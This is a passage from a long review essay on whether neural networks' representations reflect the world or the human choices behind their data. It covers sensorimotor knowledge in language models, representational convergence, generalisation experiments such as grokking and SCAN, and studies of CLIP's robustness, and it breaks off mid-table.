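Studies of people born with little or no sight had already suggested that language can carry knowledge of colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that these people's judgements about colour concepts resemble those of sighted people. But blind people also have touch and other senses that correlate with visual knowledge, so these studies cannot isolate what comes from language in the way that studying a model trained only on text can.

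Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, how large or how easy to picture something is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with parts of the body. The table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

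| Model | Training data | General properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the human level on any scale for the senses or actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

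They also think that training on images helped, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most related to vision. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was about as large for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15), and they attribute this advantage to richer text. Neither group could settle the question, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Gemini's results are another reason for doubt, because images did not bring it to the human level even on the visual scale.

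Further training on human ratings can close much of the gap between models and people. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They compared how the model and people arranged a separate set of 1,572 words by sensory and bodily experience. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the model's agreement with people about actions, from 0.11 to 0.35.

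A few thousand ratings could hardly have taught the model about each new word separately, so it must have used knowledge it already had. Something besides its lack of a body had therefore been limiting it. But the improvement still depended on people who had smelled flowers and could describe the experience.

### Social and spatial knowledge

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* tests basic concepts in 11 areas, from social interactions such as helping and deceiving to spatial relations such as left and right. The researchers can swap different people, objects and places into its 4,374 items to separate knowledge of a concept from familiarity with particular words. All 20 open-weight models tested, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties and worst on physical and spatial relations.

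We would expect this order if models learn mainly from what people choose to write about. Novels and news reports often describe people helping and deceiving one another, but seldom mention that a cup is to the left of a plate. But spatial questions may just be harder for a text model, because "left" depends on where the observer stands. Counting how often a corpus describes each kind of relation would help separate these explanations.

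Newer models have largely overcome the basic spatial weakness. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* describes particles on a grid in words, lists between 10 and 200 moves and turns, and asks where the particles end up or which way they face. GPT-4.1 scored 15%, o3 scored 77% and GPT-5.4 scored 99%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, but only o3 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which can let it calculate each move without needing a text that describes the final position. Better descriptions of space in the training data are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

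Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* tested 16 models on 80 questions about three-dimensional scenes. Nine models made no mistakes on the basic relations between objects, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 93.8%. All 16 failed both to calculate the direction of a step to the left and to give an angle the correct sign. Snap traces many such errors to conventions, such as the order in which to multiply two vectors. Programmers set these conventions, which differ from one program to another. The remaining errors may therefore reflect the mixture of human conventions in the training data more than a difficulty with space itself.

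### Photographs also reflect people's choices

Unlike text, a photograph records light directly, but people still decide what to photograph. They photograph weddings more often than car parks, hold the camera upright, and stand where the subject fills the frame. They then choose which pictures to publish and how to label them. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds, a division that reflects human interests more than differences in the light recorded.

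People's choices in preparing data can measurably affect a network. For example, image generators trained on CelebA-HQ linked the two eyes partly because someone had centred the faces. By contrast, the power-law correlations in Ruderman and Bialek's woodland photographs would also appear in most other photographers' pictures of the woods.

Language can also shape what a network learns from pictures. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which adding language to the training of image networks made their representations much more like people's. This shows that words contribute to human-like vision, but not how much of the structure in unlabelled photographs came from the photographer.

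### One world, or one set of authors?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT set out the rival view, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that models' internal representations converge as the models grow and improve, whatever their design or type of data, and that the common endpoint reflects the statistical structure of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Quanta Magazine compares the models to the prisoners and their data to the shadows.

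Huh and colleagues' evidence was that better language models are more similar to vision models. One way to measure this is to take $n$ photographs with captions, give the photographs to model $A$ and the captions to model $B$, and list the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

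Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and $k$ is 10. If a picture of a harbour shares three of its 10 neighbours with its caption, it contributes 0.3, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but asks what the models are converging towards. High overlap between captions and photographs doesn't settle this, because people produced both. If photographers and writers both associate boats with harbours, models trained on photographs or captions will too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on similar grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It allows the more modest reading that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For captioned photographs, that includes the people who took and described them.

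### How much of the convergence is real?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two complete tables of similarities between items, $K$ and $L$, after centring them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the tables match, apart from their overall scale. But if two unrelated networks represent a small set of items with very long lists of numbers, each may place every item at about the same distance from every other. The two tables then look alike even though neither contains useful information about the items. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. This gives larger networks more chances of a high score, because two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer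 networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling which items were paired. After the correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap still rose. They concluded that as models grow, their representations become more similar in which items are close together but not in the overall arrangement, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

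Their correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that applying it to the best score across layers can remove the growth in CKA, so whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global agreement harder to interpret.

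Architecture also contributes. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, whereas trained models had 0.612. The paper concludes that shared design and shared data statistics explain what the trained models have in common, without the need for a common model of reality. The figure for untrained models is a good reason not to treat raw scores as evidence of learning. It is weaker evidence that training makes models less alike, because CKA easily gives high scores to networks that have learned nothing. None of these tests separates the structure of the world from structure that people added, because they all use text or pictures that people made.

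### Models of matter

Models trained on atomic structures provide a better test, because people did not sort the atoms into categories by writing about them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others take a molecule written as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Chemists did, however, devise that notation and choose which structures to include.

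The models still had similar representations. On small molecules, some models that read text notation were more similar to models that read coordinates than any language model had been to a vision model. The two formats contain much the same information here, because the notation records which atoms are bonded and these molecules are close to their most stable shapes, whereas a caption leaves out far more of a photograph. Among models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors were also more similar to the best model. The main measure was neighbour-based, the kind whose results held up after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and a global measure gave similar results.

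The human-description argument cannot easily explain this convergence, so the Platonic hypothesis is right that a common physical subject can make models alike. Language models may still converge for a different reason. These models also don't test Lupyan and colleagues' prediction, because nobody uses a model of crystals to draw analogies or infer what someone believes.

Convergence also depends on the training data. In the same experiments, Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. Two models with very similar designs, both called MACE, learned very different representations after one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials. The same laws of physics govern both, but each model's training data covered only part of what those laws produce.

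Edamadaka and colleagues tested models trained mostly on materials with unfamiliar molecules. Nearly all the models defaulted to the same representation, which contained little information about the molecules. By the global measure, their representations were more similar to one another than they had been on familiar materials, but the model examined most closely predicted energies less accurately.

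## What kind of data leads a network to learn a general rule?

Edamadaka and colleagues' models depended more on their training data than on their architecture. But a network can fit the same training data by learning either a general rule or something narrower that happens to work. To find out what determines which one a network learns, researchers train small networks on artificial tasks where they know the rule and control every example.

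### Two ways to complete a sequence

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) gave a network a three-word sequence and the first two words of another sequence with the same pattern, and the network had to supply the missing word. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, so the answer to "lamp moss lamp, rope drum" is "rope". In an ABB pattern the third word repeats the second, so the answer to "lamp moss moss, rope drum" is "drum".

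Suppose that in the training data "lamp" and "rope" only ever play the part of A, and "moss" and "drum" only ever play the part of B. Two methods then fit every example:

- **The rule.** Compare the third word with the first two. If it matches the first, repeat the fourth word, and if it matches the second, repeat the fifth.
- **The token association.** Look only at the third word. If it is "lamp" or "rope", repeat the fourth word, and if it is "moss" or "drum", repeat the fifth.

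Test sequences from the same source can't separate the two methods, but sequences that reverse the words' roles can.

| Sequence | Answer by the rule | Answer by association |
|---|---|---|
| Usual roles, ABA: lamp moss lamp, rope drum | rope | rope |
| Usual roles, ABB: lamp moss moss, rope drum | drum | drum |
| Reversed roles, ABA: moss lamp moss, drum rope | drum | rope |
| Reversed roles, ABB: moss lamp lamp, drum rope | rope | drum |

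The association is a shortcut, like the fruit grower's white wall, and it gets every reversed sequence wrong. But reversal doesn't expose all shortcuts. A network could sort the words into two groups and always choose whichever of the last two words is in the same group as the third word. That method gives the right answer in all four rows without checking whether any word repeats.

### Swapping a role inside the network

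Li and Webb therefore also looked inside their networks, which were transformers with the design of GPT-2 Small and about 86 million parameters. They averaged the activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA sequences, and again over 1,000 ABB sequences made from the same words. The difference between the two averages should reflect the pattern and not the particular words. On a new ABA sequence, they changed the activations $z$ at the third word of every layer to

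$$z - \bar z_{\text{ABA}} + \bar z_{\text{ABB}},$$

and left the words alone. If the network uses a general record of the pattern, it should now answer "drum" after "lamp moss lamp, rope drum". The flip rate is the share of test sequences for which the network switches to exactly the answer that the other rule would give. Like the edits to the Othello board, this tests whether the network uses what it represents.

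| What the researchers varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | Most diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training sequences | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Role-token bias (share of words tied to one role) | 100% | About 0% | 0% | 98% |

The first row is the least informative, because networks trained on very few sequences also failed ordinary tests. The last row is the most informative, because accuracy on ordinary test sequences stayed near its maximum at every level of bias while the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Someone who checked only this accuracy could not have told that the networks were solving the task in different ways.

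The networks with two rules learned three-word patterns, but those with ten rules learned five-word patterns such as ABCBA, so pattern length may explain part of the difference. The 98% is hard to reconcile with the 5%, because the paper's appendix gives a vocabulary of 100 words for both. The bias experiment used more training sequences, which might explain the discrepancy. The fall in the flip rate as bias rises is better evidence than its initial value.

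The reversed sequences gave similar results. With 100 words and full bias, the networks failed them. With a much larger vocabulary, they passed at every level of bias, although a network using the group-matching shortcut would have passed too. Li and Webb attribute the improvement to diverse data making shortcuts less workable. A network can easily learn the usual role of each of 100 words, but with 10,000 words, learning to compare them is easier than learning each one's role.

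The networks with small vocabularies did eventually change method, and their flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had levelled off. With 50 words, the change took about 6.5 times as much training as reaching good accuracy. A much smaller transformer, with half a million parameters, skipped the first stage and already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. A network's size can therefore matter as well as its data.

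### The same rule without attention

Li and Webb tested whether the rule came more from the transformer's architecture than from the data, since attention compares words by taking dot products, which seems ideal for detecting that one word repeats another. They removed features of the transformer one at a time, including the dot products, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. They then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

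The perceptron also had a lower flip rate as role-token bias rose, and it failed on the reversed sequences under the same conditions as the transformer. Attention is therefore not necessary for learning the rule, and it isn't sufficient either, since transformers learned the shortcut when the data allowed it. But on CIFAR10 the perceptron did much worse than the convolutional networks, so how much architecture matters evidently depends on the task.

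Despite this result, architecture is still relevant to this task. The perceptron needed about 40,000 training steps to master it, twice as many as the transformer. The perceptron also gave each word the same embedding in every position, which makes repetition easier to detect. The main comparison used a vocabulary of 10,000 words, where the data was already diverse enough to bring the standard transformer to 100%, so a better architecture could not have scored higher.

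Li and Webb found the same pattern in a second task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall". Tying words to roles reduced the flip rate in this task from 100% to 44%.

### Training on part of the task space

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how varied the training tasks must be before a transformer can learn tasks unlike any of them.

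Each task was a hidden list of ten weights, $w$. The transformer received up to 50 examples, each with ten input numbers $x$ and the output $y = w\cdot x$, and had to predict the output for a new input. With only two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, the inputs 1 and 2 would give $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$.

The squares of the weights always added up to 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The researchers trained the transformers only on tasks within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. These tasks form a cap on the sphere, and the cap grows with the angle until it covers the whole sphere at 180 degrees. The researchers then tested the transformers on tasks from the whole sphere, including the far side.

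When the cap extended to less than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on tasks inside it, but when it extended further, they did equally well on the whole sphere. The threshold was the same for transformers with two, three or ten layers and for different numbers of weights, but random noise in the outputs raised it to about 135 degrees.

The 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere in the ten dimensions of the main experiment, compared with 75% in three dimensions. The tasks left out of training still included near-opposites of the most central training tasks, for which almost every output has the opposite sign. The transformers generalised to these even though every training task was at least 55 degrees away.

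A statistician who knew the training distribution exactly and used it optimally would never infer a task outside the cap. The transformers did better outside the cap than such a statistician would, because they had not fitted the training distribution that closely. But the specialised transformers were more accurate than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, when given only a few examples of a task inside a small cap. The narrower solution is therefore better when the training tasks are all alike and future tasks will be like them.

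Both the number and the variety of tasks mattered. Among 480 models, those trained on few tasks memorised them, those trained on many similar tasks generalised only inside the cap, and those trained on many varied tasks generalised everywhere.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer. Suppose there are ten inputs, and every training task uses either the first two or the next two. With enough examples in its input, the model can also learn tasks that mix all four inputs, although no training task did so. If the test tasks are tilted by an angle $\theta$ towards the unused inputs, the expected squared error is

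$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of directions that the training tasks cover, here 4, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. Without noise, a tilt of 30 degrees gives an error of 1, and a tilt of 90 degrees gives 4, which is no better than always answering zero.

Kwon and colleagues take this to explain why in-context learning sometimes works out of distribution. It can't fully explain Goddard and colleagues' threshold, because even a narrow cap contains tasks that together cover all ten directions.

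### Memorising first and generalising later

The delayed change in Li and Webb's networks resembles an effect that Power, Burda and colleagues found in modular arithmetic and reported in *Grokking* (2022). In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation and tested them on the rest. They gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

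A transformer trained on half the equations in the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost all of the other half right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

Longer training could partly make up for less data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of the table removed from the training data made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most alternatives.

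However, an exact rule and plenty of data were not always enough. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the transformers memorised the equations as if the answers were random, and never generalised within the available training time, even with 95% of the table. This supports one part of the minimal claim, that structure has to suit the network.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms of the form

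$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. With $k=1$, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network adds up the scores for five values of $k$, from 14 to 52. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. The network therefore uses the circle in its calculation, whereas the circle of months might only reflect how often words co-occur.

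They also found that the network built this mechanism gradually while its test accuracy was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularisation, although Power and colleagues' slowest example used no weight decay.

A network can learn general patterns before particular cases. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with broad word classes divided into narrower ones. It learned the broad classes by step 24,000, the intermediate ones by 69,000 and the narrowest by 134,000, so early in training it applied the grammar too widely. Unlike the arithmetic networks, large language models have little chance to memorise their training data by repetition because,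 as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, they usually go through it about once.

### From "jump" to "jump twice"

People who understand "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understand "jump twice". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that neural networks learn only associations and so can't combine parts in this systematic way. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this claim on recurrent networks, which were then the standard for translation. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions.

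| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" came from the data. The action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of how it combines with other actions, but they had none for jumping. When Lake and Baroni added 8, 16 and 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38%, 78% and 88%. They concluded that networks of this kind could not extract systematic rules and needed many examples to make up for it.

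Later experiments suggest that the training data had too few verbs for the networks to learn to treat verbs as a class. SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), Arkil Patel and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks could generalise to "jump" if the training data simply contained more verbs.

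Moisio and colleagues found the same for larger structures. They trained transformers to turn English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects in training, and accuracy was 1.7% on a test that used them as subjects. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", but still never used the tested kind as a subject. With all these additions, accuracy rose to 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds made no difference.

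But more diversity can also make generalisation worse. In versions of SCAN with 90 extra verbs, Moisio and colleagues added 90 new kinds of verb phrase while keeping the amount of data about the same. Accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76%, probably because there were fewer examples of each kind. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a similar problem with number sequences. A transformer learned one rule from 30% of its examples, but failed when the training data also included 5% of the examples of a second rule. Larger amounts of data from another rule could help.

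Lake and Baroni later trained a network on a constantly changing stream of compositional tasks, so that it had to practise combining parts in new ways. They report in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that it became about as systematic as people. Fodor's argument therefore doesn't hold for neural networks in general, although this network needed training designed to make it systematic.

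### Rules that the experimenter put there

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a rule and generated the data from it. They also knew which shortcuts might compete with the rule, so they could vary the data in ways that would make those shortcuts fail. Li and Webb could put the same words in different roles because they knew that roles mattered. Nobody has a list of such shortcuts for a corpus of web pages, where many regularities have exceptions and several rules may each partly fit a sentence.

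Li and Webb's small networks also developed only some of the attention heads that researchers have found in large language models. They had heads that identify the pattern, but not the two further kinds that large models use to apply it. Li and Webb suspect that networks would need to train on a greater variety of rules to develop those two.

The results are evidence against a strict version of the ceiling claim, since the networks did well on words in reversed roles, on tasks from the far side of a sphere and on combinations left out of training. But in each case, the same rule generated both the training examples and the test. The experiments show that a network can extend a rule well beyond its examples, which is easier than finding a rule that the data gives no evidence for.

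Some evidence comes from more realistic tasks. *DIVE* (2026) trained language models to use tools such as search engines. Training on 12,000 tasks from several domains improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than training on 48,000 tasks of a single kind. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), program-writing models trained on diverse data solved about 19% of problems from each of three sources. Models trained on one narrower source solved 30.5% of problems from that source but only about 10% from the others. Diversity made the models more reliable across sources but lowered their best score. Some models trained on a restricted range of programs still did far worse on programs outside that range.

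## Do image models pass tests on new kinds of data because they have seen similar data?

Li and Webb generated all their training examples themselves, but nobody has looked through the hundreds of millions of web pictures that developers use to train large image models. If such a model recognises a pencil sketch of a violin, it may have generalised from photographs of violins, or it may have trained on other sketches of them.

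### How a shifted test works

Researchers usually build an out-of-distribution test by keeping ImageNet's classes and taking the pictures from a different source. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals. ImageNet-C instead contains existing photographs altered with blur, noise and similar distortions.

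Accuracy on such a test doesn't show by itself how well a model copes with the shift, because models that do better on ordinary ImageNet pictures tend to do better on the new ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which covers 204 models, therefore introduced *effective robustness*, the accuracy under shift minus the accuracy predicted from the ordinary test:

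$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the scores of standard models. In an invented example, standard models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on ordinary photographs score 30%, 40% and 50% on sketches. A new model scores 70% on photographs and 55% on sketches. The curve predicts 40% on sketches, so the new model's effective robustness is 55 − 40 = 15 percentage points. The standard model that scores 80% and 50% lies on the curve, so its effective robustness is zero.

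Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a training technique lowers a standard model's accuracy from 75% to 65% on the original test and from 45% to 40% on sketches. Its effective robustness rises from 0 to 5 points. The 2020 paper therefore also uses relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a technique causes, which is minus 5 points here. No model in its tests achieved a large gain on both measures.

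*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training algorithms designed for unfamiliar kinds of data on seven collections of datasets. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best of these algorithms.

### Regularities that people do not notice

Shortcuts explain some failures on shifted tests. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were biased towards texture, and that relying more on shape made them more accurate and robust. A network that recognises cats by their fur will do well on photographs but badly on line drawings. Backgrounds can also mislead a network, and ObjectNet's random backgrounds make that shortcut useless.

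Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use regularities people can't see, as well as ones they can, such as textures and backgrounds. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the networks or accidents of limited data.

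Ilyas and colleagues built a training set out of adversarial examples. For instance, they might take a photograph of a dog, alter it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". To a person, the collection looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

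| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because if every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that relies on a dog's visible appearance will label the dogs in the test as cats. The new network scored 43.7%, when chance is 10%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also distinguishes cats in unaltered photographs.

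Ilyas and colleagues call such regularities non-robust features. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

If a feature has an average agreement of 0.3, but an invisible change can lower it by 0.5, its worst-case average is −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can use it to make the network err. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network that was much harder to fool.

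In these experiments, the networks did well because the data contained real regularities, which supports the minimal claim. But the people who took and labelled the photographs didn't know these regularities were there. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the experiments don't show whether the regularities belong to cats and dogs or only to the way people gathered the pictures.

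Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network. People can sometimes detect the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people did much better than chance at guessing how computers would label adversarial images.

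Still, a person can't tell just by looking whether a test picture resembles the training data in the ways that matter to a network.

### Captions or pictures?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was far more robust than earlier models. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text, so that each picture's embedding would be close to that of its own text and far from those of other texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

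In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning from language explained CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then trained one set of networks on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same curve on most shifted tests, so the text had added no effective robustness.

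Fang and colleagues then tested whether a network could match CLIP's robustness without language training. They used about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, which do produce robust models under CLIP-style training. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The wording of the phrases and CLIP's loss function also made little difference to robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

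Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution, and specifically from the diversity of that distribution. Their experiments support the claim about the training distribution better than the claim about diversity. Web collections are more varied than ImageNet, but they also contain many more sketches and paintings. CLIP might therefore have learned more general features, or it might merely have trained on pictures like those in the tests.

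### Removing lookalikes

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers removed pictures from the training data and retrained CLIP. OpenAI's collection is private, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that about 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data to 69% on those with a near-duplicate.

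They then removed the LAION pictures that most resembled the test sketches. For each sketch, they used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. If that similarity was 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. No remaining LAION picture was therefore more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet training picture was.

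Removing the lookalikes took 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures out of CLIP's training data, and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score only about 14%. CLIP therefore kept a lead of about 31 points, a gap called effective robustness, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test pictures could not be the main explanation for its performance.

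### Removing whole styles

A year later, several of the same researchers qualified this conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They removed a whole style of picture from the training data instead of individual lookalikes. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million pictures each and evaluated them on cleaned versions of the usual tests.

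| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, but none on photographs, when it was trained without renditions. It lost a similar proportion with training sets ranging from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so training on more photographs is unlikely to recover the lost accuracy.

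The two removal experiments seem to disagree because they removed different things. Deleting lookalikes might remove a sketch of a dog that resembled one in the test, but it left sketches of other animals and many other drawings. After the researchers pruned the lookalikes of six tests from a version of LAION, at least 6.4% of its pictures were still renditions, as measured by classifiers they built later, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The 2024 experiment shows that CLIP needs other pictures in the same style as the test pictures, though the 2023 experiment shows that these needn't be near-copies.

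Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's out-of-distribution generalisation as largely an illusion. That is fair for tests of renditions, but the model did transfer something from photographs to drawings, since 17.8% accuracy is well above chance on tests with hundreds of possible answers. How much it transferred is uncertain. The researchers set their classifier to be right about 98% of the time when it called a picture a photograph, so about a million of the 57 million "photographs" could have been something else.

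Training on more photographs also let models reach the same accuracy on renditions after seeing far fewer of them.

### From a sketch of a cat to a sketch of a dog

The lookalike experiment did not settle whether CLIP can combine what it has learned about sketches with what it has learned about dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on data mixtures and controlling which classes appeared in which styles. They always tested the models on sketches of the same classes.

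| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
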